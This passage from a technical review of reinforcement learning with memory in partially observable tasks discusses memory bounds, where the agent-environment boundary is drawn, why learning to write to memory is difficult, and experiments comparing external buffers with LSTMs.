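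This many bits is always enough when u is finite, apart from that detail about the start, but a task may need far fewer. In the load-unload problem with five locations, the cart starts in a known location and its moves never fail, so its history always determines where it is and whether it is loaded. When it observes the middle, it may be in any of three locations, either empty or loaded, which makes six possible belief states. With three observations, two actions and u = 6, the formula gives 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 bits, although one bit is enough to solve the task.

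Part of this excess comes from the coding scheme. Each move's result is predictable, so the cart could use only three bits to record which of the six situations comes next. Two of those bits are still unnecessary for good behaviour. The condition requires the memory to distinguish all six beliefs, but the cart only has to distinguish empty from loaded, since it should go right in all three empty situations and left in all three loaded ones.

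The conditions for the buffers are also sufficient but not necessary. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that Ok and Kk are sufficiently expressive if the belief state depends only on the last k observations, and that OAk is sufficiently expressive if it depends only on the last k observation-action pairs. The cart can move back and forth in the middle for any number of steps, so the last k steps don't always reveal where it is, however large k is. The conditions therefore fail for every k, yet an Ok or OAk memory with one slot is enough for an optimal policy, because the agent can choose to save only what it observes at the ends.

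*Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) measures more directly how much return is lost when memory is limited. For each number of bits B, it defines a gap between the optimal return and the best return with at most 2ᴮ internal states. A gap of zero means that B bits are enough, however many belief states there are. In the two-room problem with R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the gap, averaged over the two starting rooms, is 9 with no memory and 0 with one bit. The gap is harder to calculate than the bound because it requires finding the best policy of each size.

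### When there are infinitely many belief states

If u is infinite, the formula gives no finite number of bits. This happens even in simple problems such as the tiger problem, where each further sound from the left raises the agent's belief that the tiger is on that side, but never to 1. The agent can therefore hold infinitely many different beliefs after hearing the same sound.

Two bits are still enough for the optimal policy, which opens a door when one side leads by two sounds. Before each new sound, the memory only has to record whether the left leads by one, the right leads by one, or the two sides are tied. That takes three of the four settings, and the fourth marks the start of a round, before the agent has heard anything informative. The policy doesn't use finer differences between beliefs, so the memory doesn't have to preserve them.

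*Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* points out that an optimal policy may be infinitely large, in which case no finite memory can represent it exactly. But according to Aberdeen and Baxter, a controller with a large enough finite number of internal states can approximate the optimal policy as accurately as desired.

With discounting, a policy needs only finite memory to come close to the optimum. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, a policy that acts optimally for 51 steps and arbitrarily afterwards loses at most 2 × 0.9⁵¹/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.09. It needs to record at most 50 past observation-action pairs. With four observations and two actions, each pair takes 3 bits, so 150 bits and a step counter are enough. This argument does not work for long-run average reward, because late steps count as much as early ones. But *Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs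 with Long-Run Average Objectives* (2019) proves that, for every POMDP and every margin greater than zero, some finite-memory policy comes within that margin of the optimum.

### What changes when the boundary moves

Moving memory from the environment into the agent doesn't change the probability of any run or its rewards. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, similarly points out that the expected return of a fixed policy doesn't depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. It can be estimated by running the policy many times and averaging the returns. Many other quantities in reinforcement learning do depend on the boundary.

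| | Memory in the environment | Memory in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each run | same | same |
| Rewards and expected return | same | same |
| What the agent observes | ⟨o, m⟩ | o |
| What counts as an action | ⟨a, w⟩ | a |
| What value estimates refer to | observations that include the memory | ordinary observations, or the agent's history |
| What random exploration changes | actions and writes | actions only, unless the designer also adds noise to the internal state |
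| What resetting the environment erases | the world's state and the memory | the world's state only |

In the load-unload cart, the boundary between agent and environment affects the values assigned to the middle but not the optimal policy's return. With γ = 0.9 and joined writes, that return is 0.478 from the start, wherever the boundary lies. If the bit is part of the observation, the middle has an average value of 0.593 when the bit is 0 and 0.903 when it is 1. If the bit is inside the agent and an algorithm assigns a single value to the middle, that value is 0.748, the average over both trips.

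Jiang shows that such differences can affect theoretical guarantees even when the algorithm and its data stay the same. In his smallest example, two situations are equally likely, and the only action earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so the agent earns 0.5 on average wherever the boundary is drawn. The algorithm predicts 0.5 in both situations. If the boundary hides the difference between them, this prediction is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. If the boundary reveals the difference, the prediction is wrong in both situations, and the same theorem guarantees only −0.5.

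Exploration can change the behaviour, because a learning algorithm normally adds randomness to whatever it treats as an action. Suppose the cart takes a random joined action 10% of the time. Half of its joined actions write the wrong bit, so each write has a 5% chance of being wrong. Over seven steps, the chance of at least one wrong write is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. If a fixed rule inside the agent updates the bit instead, the same exploration can still send the cart the wrong way but cannot corrupt the bit. The equivalence holds for any given policy, including its random choices, but a learning algorithm may not try the same policies under both descriptions.

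The effect of a reset also depends on whether the memory is part of the agent or the environment. An external memory starts each episode with contents drawn from η. If the bit is inside the agent and only the environment restarts, the cart may begin the next episode with a 1 left over from the last delivery. Unless its policy clears the bit at the left end, the cart will then turn back before it reaches the load. Jiang describes a similar ambiguity in planning methods that return to the current state to try several futures. Copying the simulator's entire memory also restores its random-number generator, so the same actions always lead to the same future, whereas replaying past observations and actions restores only what the agent could know.

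The two formulations can also differ in what information the agent has about its memory. Aberdeen and Baxter note that an algorithm with an internal controller has access to the probabilities of moving between its internal states. It can therefore average over those moves exactly instead of sampling them, which removes some of the noise. An algorithm that treats memory as an unknown part of the environment cannot do this.

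### Whether the boundary is only a modelling choice

The idea that memory depends on the observer is older than reinforcement learning. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby discussed it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). According to *The Black Box*, a summary of one of the book's chapters, he concluded that memory is a name for what the observer cannot see. Someone who sees only the cart's location will see it go right from location 3 at one time and left at another, and will have to explain the difference by something in its past, but someone who also sees the bit can predict each move from the present alone. *Ashby's notion of memory and the ontology of technical evolution* (2009) takes from his work the point that a learning machine doesn't need its own memory if the present state of its environment reveals what it needs to know about the past.

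Jiang likewise treats the agent's boundary as subjective. His main example is a program that shrinks the image from a video game before it reaches a neural network. A researcher can count the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the agent. If the network and its training stay the same, many existing algorithms behave identically under either description. The same applies to the cart's bit if exploration and resets also stay the same.

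In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from memory to agency. In the account of agency they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on prior choices, which they call a reference frame. For the boundary, they borrow Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings.

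Their argument about adaptation applies directly to memoryless policies. A policy that always responds to an input in the same way is fixed by one standard, but adaptive by another because its output changes with its input. If the agent's boundary encloses only the cart's policy, the agent is a fixed rule that maps ⟨o, m⟩ to ⟨a, w⟩. If the boundary also encloses the bit, the agent's response to the middle of the track changes after it has collected a load.

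Several boundaries can be workable without being equally good. Abel and colleagues call the underlying choices arbitrary, but they leave open how to choose a frame and suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion. One of Jiang's results shows why the choice can matter in practice. Suppose an expert's boundary gives it access to the state of the random-number generator, and it demonstrates the best policy for an agent with that access. Its demonstrations can be completely useless to a learner that sees only the screen, because the expert is responding to information the learner never receives.

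Physical facts can also give reasons to prefer one boundary over another. Another program may be able to read or alter an external store without touching the policy, and the store may survive when the policy is replaced. Ashby tests whether one part of a system affects another by changing the first part, holding everything else fixed and seeing whether the second part behaves differently. Flipping the cart's bit in the middle of the track reverses the cart's next move, so the bit affects the policy wherever the boundary lies. We can also check what else can flip the bit and what erases it, which gives reasons to place it inside or outside the policy.

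These reasons still depend on the question. An engineer protecting the cart from tampering should treat a bit that other programs can change as part of the environment, while someone predicting the cart's movements from its ordinary observations will do better to treat the bit as part of the agent. The reply therefore shows that the choice of boundary need not be arbitrary, but not that one boundary is correct for every purpose. For questions about learning, the relevant facts include which choices the training process scores as actions and which it treats as steps in a calculation. Records of the agent's behaviour alone cannot show this, because the same run has the same probability under both descriptions.

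## Why memory-writing actions are hard to learn

A memory can be large enough to hold everything an optimal policy needs and still be very hard to learn to use. Adding memory rarely turns a POMDP into an MDP. The agent sees the memory contents m exactly, but what it can infer from m about the past depends on how it has been writing to memory, which changes as it learns.

### The recall task

Toro Icarte and colleagues show the problem with a three-step task. Every state produces the same observation, and the agent has three actions, a₁, a₂ and a₃. It earns a reward of 1 if it takes them in that order and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has an OA1 memory, the one-slot buffer that can save an observation together with the action taken. Because the observation never changes, the buffer is effectively either empty or holding one of the three actions. A memoryless policy can solve the task by saving at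 every step and taking a₁ when the buffer is empty, a₂ when it holds a₁, and a₃ when it holds a₂.

No history-based policy can do better, yet the memory-augmented environment is not an MDP. When the buffer holds a₂, the agent observes the same thing whether it took a₁ before a₂ or a₂ was its first action, but taking a₃ earns 1 in the first case and nothing in the second.

This misleads Q-learning, a standard algorithm for MDPs. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the discounted return from each action at each observation. After every step it moves that estimate towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate at the next observation. Suppose the agent already follows the optimal policy and its estimates are correct:

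- With a₂ in the buffer, a₃ is worth 1.
- With a₁ in the buffer, a₂ is worth γ.
- With an empty buffer, a₁ is worth γ².

The agent now explores by taking a₂ first and saving it. It receives no reward, but the highest estimated value with a₂ in the buffer is 1. The one-step update therefore moves the value of this wrong first action towards γ, although its true value is 0. At γ = 0.95, the wrong action has an estimated value of 0.95 and the right one 0.9025, so Q-learning abandons the optimal policy. The agent then receives no reward, the estimate for a₃ falls, and starting with a₂ no longer looks better. Toro Icarte and colleagues checked the learned policy every 10,000 steps and found that its reward kept jumping between 1 and 0.

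They call such a misleading transition a non-Markovian shortcut. Free bits create more of these shortcuts than the OA1 buffer does. The recall task needs two bits, because the policy has to distinguish three situations. Suppose it writes 01 after a₁ and 10 after a₂. On the first step, the write 10 can be combined with any of the three ordinary actions, so there are three shortcuts worth γ, compared with one for the OA1 buffer. On the second step, a₁ and a₃ combined with the write 10 both get the same estimate as the correct action. In the experiment, Q-learning was less stable with two free bits than with the buffer.

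### Recording events that never happened

One-step learning can also make it seem worthwhile to record an event that never happened, which free bits allow the agent to do. Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate this with the gravity domain, a small grid containing a cookie and a button. Eating the cookie earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. While a force that the agent can't observe is on, an attempt to move up sends the agent down instead with probability 0.9. Pressing the button toggles the force, which is on at the start of each episode, so the agent should press the button once and then go to the cookie. One bit is enough to record whether the force is on.

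Suppose the agent passes a certain cell on its way to the button. From there, it needs four actions to press the button, four more to return to the cell, and six more to reach the cookie. At γ = 0.95, the cell's value is 0.95¹³, or 0.51, on the way out and 0.95⁵, or 0.77, on the way back. The observations on the two visits differ only in the memory bit. If the agent steps sideways towards the cookie on the way out and writes "off", it reaches an observation that it has previously seen only with the force off. The one-step estimate for this move is 0.77, which is higher than the 0.51 for continuing to the button, so the agent heads for the cookie with the force still pulling it down.

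With one free bit of memory, neither Q-learning nor a method using five-step returns learned to solve the gravity domain consistently. An O1 memory, which can hold only an observation the agent has made, worked much better.

### Returns over many steps

One remedy is to rely less on the estimate at the next observation and more on the rewards that follow. An n-step return sums the rewards from n steps, then adds an estimate of the rest. In the recall task with an OA1 memory, two steps are enough to show that the first action was wrong. After a₂ and a₃, the buffer holds a₃. No reward can follow once it does, so the two-step return is 0.

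Two-step returns are not always enough with free bits. For example, the required sequence might have four actions, and the policy might use the contents 00, 01, 10 and 11 to count its steps, leaving the bits at 11 after the last one. An agent that writes 11 on its first step will take the fourth action on its second step, earn nothing and find the bits at 11 again, where its value estimate is 1. The two-step return for this mistake is γ², which is higher than the correct first action's value of γ³. A Monte Carlo return, which covers the whole episode, avoids this error because it uses no estimates, but it is noisier because it includes the effects of every random event up to the end of the episode.

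Toro Icarte and colleagues found that twenty-step returns did far better than five-step returns in the gravity domain. They used an actor-critic method, which adjusts action probabilities directly, guided by learned values. The five-step version also improved when its buffer had two slots instead of one, since a longer record leaves fewer situations that look alike.

Sarsa(λ) uses the parameter λ to move between one-step and Monte Carlo learning. It keeps a trace for each observation-action pair the agent visits and multiplies that trace by γλ at every step. When a reward or a new estimate is higher or lower than expected, the algorithm corrects the value of every recent pair in proportion to its trace. With λ = 0 it corrects only the latest pair, and with λ = 1 it becomes a Monte Carlo method.

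In *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, Loch and Singh tested Sarsa(λ) on four partially observable tasks and got the best results with λ between 0.8 and 0.975. In a grid world with 46 starting cells, Sarsa(λ) found a memoryless policy that takes 416 steps in total to reach the goal from all of them, compared with 404 for an agent that sees its exact position. In a task about a shuttle between two space stations, the best memoryless policy earned 1.02 per step. Letting the policy also use the previous observation raised this to 1.37, and letting it use the previous two raised it to 1.804, about as good as planning methods that knew the task's probabilities.

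In *The Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies*, Loch cut the traces off after a fixed number of steps. One-step learning failed on three of the same four tasks, while learning with two-step traces found the best known memoryless policy on all four. Loch tried to construct a task that needed more than two steps and did not find one. The four-action sequence above suggests that tasks with writable memory may need longer traces, because the agent can create its own misleading observations.

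None of these agents could choose what to write, but agents in the gravity domain could. There, Sarsa(λ) learned to use the O1 and OA1 buffers at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1, and was most stable with O1 at λ = 0.5. With one free bit, it learned to use the memory properly only at λ = 1, and its performance was still unstable. So a λ near 1 matters most for the kind of memory that permits the most shortcuts.

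Correct values do not solve the whole problem. The value of an action at an observation is an average over the hidden states that could lie behind it:

q(o, a) = Σₛ P(s | o) q(s, a)

In an MDP, changing the policy towards the highest-valued actions always improves it or leaves it equally good. In a POMDP, the change also alters P(s | o), so the values the agent used to choose it may no longer hold. A small change to the policy alters P(s | o) only slightly, so methods that take small steps can reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Policy-gradient methods take such steps by calculating which small change in the policy's parameters would increase expected return fastest.

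### The 1999 experiments

Peshkin and colleagues compared Sarsa(λ) with VAPS (value and policy search), a policy-gradient method, on agents that write to memory. Baird and Moore introduced VAPS in *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning*. VAPS reduces a weighted sum of two errors. The first measures how far each value is from the reward plus the discounted next value, as in Sarsa. The second is the negative of the discounted reward, so reducing it increases that reward. A weight β sets the balance. At β = 1 only the second error counts, and VAPS becomes REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient algorithm. Baird and Moore proved that VAPS converges even when the agent cannot see the state, though not necessarily to the best policy.

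For β = 1, Peshkin and colleagues derived a much simpler version. It applies when the policy is a table of numbers Q(x, u), one for each observation x and action u, and the only reward comes at the end of a trial. The agent chooses u with probability proportional to e^(Q(x, u)/c). The temperature c controls how random its choices are. During a trial the algorithm only counts how often the agent takes each action. When a reward r arrives at time t, it changes each entry by

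ΔQ(x, u) = α γᵗ r · [N(x, u) − N(x) Pr(u | x)] / c

where α is the learning rate, N(x) is the number of visits to x, and N(x, u) is the number of times the agent took u there. The bracket is the difference between how often the agent took an action and how often its policy would lead one to expect. Suppose the agent visits an observation ten times and goes left twice, although its policy gives left a probability of only 0.1. The bracket is 2 − 1 = 1 for left. If right is the only alternative, it is 8 − 9 = −1 for right, so a success makes left more likely at that observation even though the agent went right more often.

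They tested VAPS(1) and Sarsa(1) on five tasks:

- a small problem that Baird and Moore had designed for VAPS, which needs no memory
- a maze with 11 states and six observations
- the load-unload problem with three locations
- the load-unload problem with five locations
- a five-location version with a second loading location, where picking up the wrong load brings a penalty instead of a reward.

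In every task except Baird and Moore's, the agent had one memory bit and used separate actions to write to it. VAPS and Sarsa(λ) both solved the first three tasks easily. For the other two, the researchers searched a broad range of settings and averaged 50 runs of 1,000 trials each. VAPS needed β at or very close to 1, and Sarsa(λ) did best with λ = 1, so neither method benefited from comparing each value with the next one on these tasks.

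With one loading location, the two algorithms did about equally well. Most runs reached the optimal length of nine steps and stayed there, though a few found the nine-step policy and then lost it. Peshkin and colleagues thought reducing the learning rate faster would probably prevent this.

With two loading locations, VAPS(1) consistently came close to the optimal policy, but Sarsa(1) did not. One wrong action in this task ruins the rest of the trial, and even an agent with a good policy will occasionally take one while exploring. Sarsa(1) then lowers the value of every action on the route, including the correct ones. With the learning rate of about 0.5 used in the experiments, one bad trial moves each value roughly halfway towards the penalty.

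VAPS(1) penalizes an unusual action much more heavily than a likely one. Suppose the policy gives the wrong action a probability of 0.05 and each correct action a probability of 0.95. For one visit, the bracket is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 for the wrong action and 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 for a correct one, so the penalty changes the wrong action's entry 19 times as much.

Peshkin and colleagues built the two-location task to show a case where VAPS might do better, so it is weak evidence of how often the difference matters. All the successes with memory also used only one bit. Toro Icarte and colleagues report that the approach did not scale to more complex tasks, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning to control free bits.

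### A better policy out of reach

Small steps and perfect value estimates can still leave an agent with a poor policy. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove this with another recall task, which has one observation, four actions and only two steps. The reward, paid at the end, depends on both actions:

| First action | then 0 | then 1 | then 2 | then 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.5 | **1** | 0.5 |
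| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | **0.75** |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 |

The best sequence is 0 then 2, which earns 1. One free bit is enough to carry it out, since the agent only has to know whether it is on its first or second step. Two bits can also record what matters about the first action, since actions 2 and 3 lead to identical rewards and don't need to be distinguished.

The proof considers an idealised version of an algorithm that Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan published in 1995. It makes these assumptions:

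- The learner knows the exact value of every action under its current policy.
- It begins by choosing all pairs of action and write with equal probability.
- At every update it moves its policy a fixed fraction of the way towards the highest-valued pair for each memory content.
- If several writes are equally good, it prefers the larger binary number, such as 11 over 10.

The memory starts at zero and there is no discounting. With one bit, the learner at first faces these values:

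| Ordinary action | Value when the bit is 0 | Value when the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.92 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1.46 | −2.38 |
| 3 | −0.48 | 0.56 |

A bit of 1 can occur only on the second step. At this stage it gives no information about the first action, so the value of each action is the average of its column in the reward table. Action 3 has the highest average. Action 2 has a low average because it earns 1 after action 0 but −0.5 or −5 after the others. When the bit is 0, the agent is more likely to be on its first step, and action 1 is best because it does the least harm when the second action is random.

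The learner therefore moves towards taking action 1 and writing 1, then taking action 3, which earns 0.75. The proof shows that the same choices still have the highest values after each update, so the learner keeps moving in that direction. Once it gets there, it cannot improve by changing only one action. Changing the first gives action 0 then action 3, which is worth 0.5, and changing the second gives action 1 then action 2, which is worth −0.5.

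The result holds for any number of free bits. With more bits, the agent could reserve one memory content for "I took action 0" and respond to it with action 2. But at the start every write is equally likely after every action, so no content has this meaning. If the other three first actions are equally common, a content must follow action 0 at least 89% of the time before action 2 becomes the best response to it. The learner's updates make action 1 with its chosen write more common and scale down everything else by the same factor, so a content that the learner does not choose stays as uninformative as it was at the start.

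The proof covers only learners that start from a perfectly uniform policy and use the tie-breaking rule, which selects one write from many that have equal value at the start. The theorem shows that having enough memory does not guarantee success, not that learners usually fail. The loss of 0.25 can be made arbitrarily large, but only by rescaling the rewards.

In the experiment, an agent with an OA1 memory escapes the trap, while an agent with five free bits does not. Whenever the OA1 agent saves, the buffer records the action it took, so "0" in the buffer means it took action 0 in the first trial. The agent can learn to respond to that "0" with action 2 even while it rarely takes action 0, which eventually makes action 0 the better first action.

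More structure does not always help, however. Toro Icarte and colleagues also give a three-step task with two actions, in which the sequence 0, 1, 0 earns the highest reward of 3. With an OA1 memory, the agent should take action 0 when the buffer holds 1. But the buffer also holds 1 if the agent started with action 1 by mistake, and taking action 0 then leads to −100. Taking action 1 instead would earn 1 after the correct start and −10 after the mistake. Compared with action 1, action 0 gains 2 after a correct start and loses 90 after a mistake, so it looks better only if correct starts outnumber mistakes by more than 45 to 1. An idealised learner that begins with random actions settles on action 1, the wrong choice. A larger memory removes the problem in this task.

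### Learning from sampled writes and from hidden states

Writing and reading have to develop together. Suppose an agent sees one of two equally likely cues, writes one bit, and later earns 1 if its action matches the cue. The bit matches the cue with probability (1 + x)/2, and the action matches the bit with probability (1 + y)/2. The agent then succeeds with probability

(1 + xy)/2

Writing to a memory bit more accurately brings no benefit if the agent ignores the bit, and reading the bit brings no benefit if it contains no information. A learner that starts with an uninformative bit and ignores it therefore has no gradient to follow.

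Aberdeen and Baxter prove a general version of this for finite-state controllers. If neither the actions nor the moves between internal states depend on the current internal state, the gradient for the memory's parameters is exactly zero. Small random starting parameters nearly meet this condition. They tested the effect on a task where the agent must read a signpost and remember its direction until a later junction. With 20 internal states, each able to lead to any other, none of ten runs learned the task. When they allowed each state to lead to only three others, so that different histories tended to end in different internal states, eight of ten runs succeeded.

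A recurrent network can have the same difficulty if its outputs ignore its hidden state. The difference between sampled writes and hidden states appears once there is some gradient to follow. For a sampled write, a policy-gradient method estimates

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ln π(wₜ | oₜ, mₜ, aₜ) · (γᵗ⁺¹rₜ₊₁ + γᵗ⁺²rₜ₊₂ + …) ]

Here J is the expected return, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters of the writing rule, and E is an average over episodes. The method makes a write more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. It can omit rₜ because the write cannot affect the reward from the same step. Ordinary actions have a similar term. *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues, 2013) extends VAPS in this way by keeping one running trace for actions and another for moves between memory states.

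A recurrent network calculates its memory instead of sampling it, so training can use backpropagation through time, which passes the gradient of a later loss back through the earlier internal states. The part of the gradient of a loss Lₜ that reaches the weights θ used to compute the memory is

Σₖ≤ₜ (∂Lₜ/∂zₜ) · (∂zₜ/∂zₜ₋₁ · … · ∂zₖ₊₁/∂zₖ) · (∂zₖ/∂θ)

where the last factor counts only the direct effect of the weights on zₖ. The product in the middle traces how a small change in the memory at step k would have altered the memory at step t. The agent's actions may still be random, and the method may still credit them by their log-probability. *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks* (2015) instead differentiates an estimated value with respect to the action and passes that gradient back through the network's memory.

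The cue example shows how much noise sampling can add. Suppose x = 0 and y = 0.1, so the true gradient with respect to x is 0.05. In each episode, the sampled-write formula gives 0 if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds, it gives +1 or −1, depending on whether the bit matched the cue. It takes about 200 episodes for the typical error in the average to fall to the size of the gradient. Subtracting the average reward of ½ from each result, a common way to reduce noise, cuts this to about 100. If the agent knows the reading and writing probabilities, it can average over the two possible bits instead of sampling one. The formula then gives 0.1 after a success and 0 after a failure, and the typical error is as small as the gradient after one episode.

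Aberdeen and Baxter built an algorithm that averages over memory states in this way. With 20 memory states and four actions, the computation per step rises from about 20 + 4 = 24 units to 20 × (20 + 4) = 480, although restricting the moves between memory states reduces this. On a robot-navigation task, the algorithm reached a slightly higher average reward than the sampling version and needed half as many simulated steps for each gradient estimate, but it took about 30 times as long to reach the same performance.

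A delay between a write and its benefit adds more noise to the gradient estimate. In Aberdeen and Baxter's sampling algorithm, a factor β (unrelated to the β in VAPS) determines how quickly credit for past choices fades. The variance of the estimate grows in proportion to 1/(1 − β), so raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 requires about ten times as many steps for the same precision. A lower β reduces the noise but introduces bias, because it gives too little credit to writes whose benefits arrive late.

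Long delays also make backpropagation difficult, because it multiplies together one factor per time step. If each factor shrinks the gradient by 10%, only 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps, and if each enlarges it by 10%, it becomes 117 times as large. *Recurrent Natural Policy Gradient for POMDPs* (2024) reports that value-learning error increased dramatically when sequences grew from 8 to 32 steps in a task that required long memory, but not in one that required only short memory.

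Backpropagation also takes more computation as the sequence gets longer, so designers often truncate it after a fixed number of steps. This saves time but biases the gradient, since a memory formed before the cut-off gets no credit for later reward. *Time-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Stateful Policies* (2023) compared truncated backpropagation with a method that samples the internal state. In tests with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, the two took similar time to train when the cut-off was five steps, but backpropagation was notably slower with longer cut-offs.

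| | Sampled write | Hidden state with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of credit | log-probability of the write times later reward | derivative of later losses with respect to the memory |
| Variance | high, because the writes are random | usually lower, though actions may still be random |
| Bias | none with complete returns; some if credit fades early | none from full backpropagation; some after truncation |
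| Computing cost | a running trace, with no pass back through the sequence | storage and a backward pass that grow with the sequence |

A designer can also avoid both kinds of gradient through time. *Learning Deep Neural Network Policies with Continuous Memory States* (2015), in which Marvin Zhang and colleagues replaced memory bits with real numbers, uses a separate optimiser to find good sequences of actions and memory values. A network then learns to imitate them, so each write has a target at the step where it occurs. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that Zhang's group needed this extra guidance because standard reinforcement learning failed with the same memory, as the reward alone gave the agent too little information about what to write.

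## Experiments comparing external memory with recurrent networks and internal capacity

After 1999, attempts to train agents with external memory had little success. Toro Icarte and colleagues blamed the free bits and unrestricted real numbers that earlier agents had to control, not external memory itself. In 2020 they tested this by using the same algorithm to train agents with each kind of external memory and agents with a recurrent network.

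### Buffers against an LSTM

The experiments trained PPO agents on six tasks, with 30 runs for each combination of task and memory. Each agent had no memory, an LSTM or one of the four external memories: free bits (Bk), the automatic buffer (Kk) or the two selective buffers (Ok and OAk). The external memories had size 6 in the two Hallway tasks and size 3 in the other four.

The Hallway tasks take place in three rooms joined by a hallway. The agent sees only the room it is in, and its moves fail 5% of the time. In one task, pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in one of two rooms. The agent earns a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then press the button again. In the other task, it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a cup of coffee behind two locked doors. Each door needs its own key, and the agent can carry only one key at a time. In the hallway, the same observations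 can require opposite moves, depending on what the agent saw earlier in the rooms.

PPO solved both tasks with an O6 or OA6 memory but did no better than a random policy with an LSTM. A selective buffer suits these tasks because the agent can save what it saw in a room and skip every observation in the hallway, however long the crossing takes. A K6 buffer drops what the agent saw in the room after six steps.

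Two more tasks came from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open a red door and then a blue one. In MemoryS7, it sees an object in a small room and must then walk to the matching object at the far end of the grid. Toro Icarte and colleagues made both tasks harder by cutting the agent's view from 8 × 8 cells to 3 × 3. Every run with an O3 or OA3 memory reached a good policy, but about half of the LSTM runs ended with a poor one.

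The last two tasks were the Atari games Pong and Seaquest, with the agent seeing one frame at a time. The agent needs only the last few frames to tell which way things are moving, so choosing what to save has little advantage over saving everything. O3 did about as well as K3 in Pong and better than the LSTM in Seaquest. OA3 did badly in these games with PPO. It did well in Pong with DDQN, a form of Q-learning that uses neural networks, but that result is an average of only three runs.

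They also timed 200,000 training steps with each memory. The table shows speeds relative to the LSTM, so a speed of 2 means training took half as long.

| Task | No memory, CPU | Ok, CPU | OAk, CPU | Ok, GPU | OAk, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, cookie | 10.87 | 9.85 | 8.24 | 2.03 | 1.92 |
| Hallway, keys | 7.40 | 5.37 | 4.32 | 2.93 | 2.75 |
| RedBlueDoors | 2.99 | 2.18 | 2.48 | 2.94 | 2.34 |
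| MemoryS7 | 2.91 | 2.80 | 2.40 | 2.07 | 2.76 |
| Pong | 1.51 | 1.51 | 0.57 | 1.71 | 0.67 |
| Seaquest | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.21 | 2.11 | 0.40 |

Agents with Ok memories trained 1.06 to 9.85 times faster than the LSTM on CPUs and 1.71 to 2.94 times faster on GPUs. OA3 was slower than the LSTM on both Atari games. In Seaquest, it took almost five times as long on CPUs, which Toro Icarte and colleagues found surprising. The table lists time per training step, not the time needed to reach a good policy.

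### How fair the comparison was

Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude that their external memories outperformed LSTMs "using the same RL agent". The agents used the same algorithm but differed in some of its settings.

| Setting | External memories | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway: learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Hallway: steps in each return | 2,048 | 128 |
| MemoryS7: learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
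| RedBlueDoors: learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Both MiniGrid tasks: steps in each return | 128 | 128 |

These differences came from attempts to improve the LSTM's performance. On MiniGrid, the experimenters started from settings another researcher had recommended for PPO with LSTMs, then tuned the learning rate for each task, which improved the LSTM's performance considerably. The LSTM agent had the same network as the other agents plus an LSTM layer, so it did not lack capacity.

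The Hallway results are harder to interpret. The LSTM's settings worked "marginally better" than the others tried, but none of them beat a random policy, so the choice is weak evidence about what a working LSTM would need. The shorter returns may also have limited its memory, because implementations of PPO usually pass gradients back only through the steps collected for one update. If this one did, an LSTM trained on 128 steps at a time could get no direct training signal for remembering something longer than that.

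The return length may also have exaggerated the speed advantage. An agent that updates every 128 steps makes 16 times as many updates as one that updates every 2,048. If the timing runs used the settings in the table, this probably explains part of the large CPU speedups on the Hallway tasks. On MiniGrid, where the return lengths matched, the selective buffers were only about two to three times as fast. (The Hallway networks were also larger, which could have contributed.)

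RedBlueDoors gives the cleanest comparison because the settings matched, and the selective buffers were still more reliable. The experiment shows that a memoryless policy with a suitable buffer can learn tasks on which a reasonable LSTM setup fails, but not that a better recurrent agent would fail too. The evidence that selective buffers work better than free bits is stronger because all the external memories used the same settings within each task.

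### Continuous memory with a teacher

*Learning Deep Neural Network Policies with Continuous Memory States* had already reported a win over LSTMs, with an external memory made of real numbers. The memory was a vector h of four or seven numbers, and the policy changed it by choosing a vector a to add:

h′ = h + a + a very small random error

A recurrent network that updates its hidden state from h to ψ(o, h) corresponds to a policy that writes a = ψ(o, h) − h. Marvin Zhang and colleagues therefore point out that their policy and its memory together form a recurrent network. They compared two ways of training such a network.

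The external-memory and LSTM policies both used guided policy search, in which a network with limited observations learns to imitate an optimiser with access to the full state. With external memory, the optimiser also supplied a target for every write, whereas the LSTM had to learn what to remember through backpropagation.

In the first task, a simulated robot arm saw which of two holes to put a peg in, but could not move until the next step. The policy with external memory found the right hole both times. A network without memory always chose the same hole, and the LSTM moved to a point between them. In the second task, the arm had to push a plate or a bottle through a horizontal or vertical slot. The network without memory managed three of the four combinations by reacting to collisions. The LSTM got the objects through the slot but could not place them accurately, while the policy with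 external memory did both. In a simple navigation task, only the policy with external memory learned to return to each of its four starting points.

The researchers tried various settings for the LSTM and kept the best. They also built a hybrid of the LSTM and the memoryless network, which did better than either on the peg task but worse than their own method. The evidence is limited because each task had only two to four conditions and the plots show one trained policy per method.

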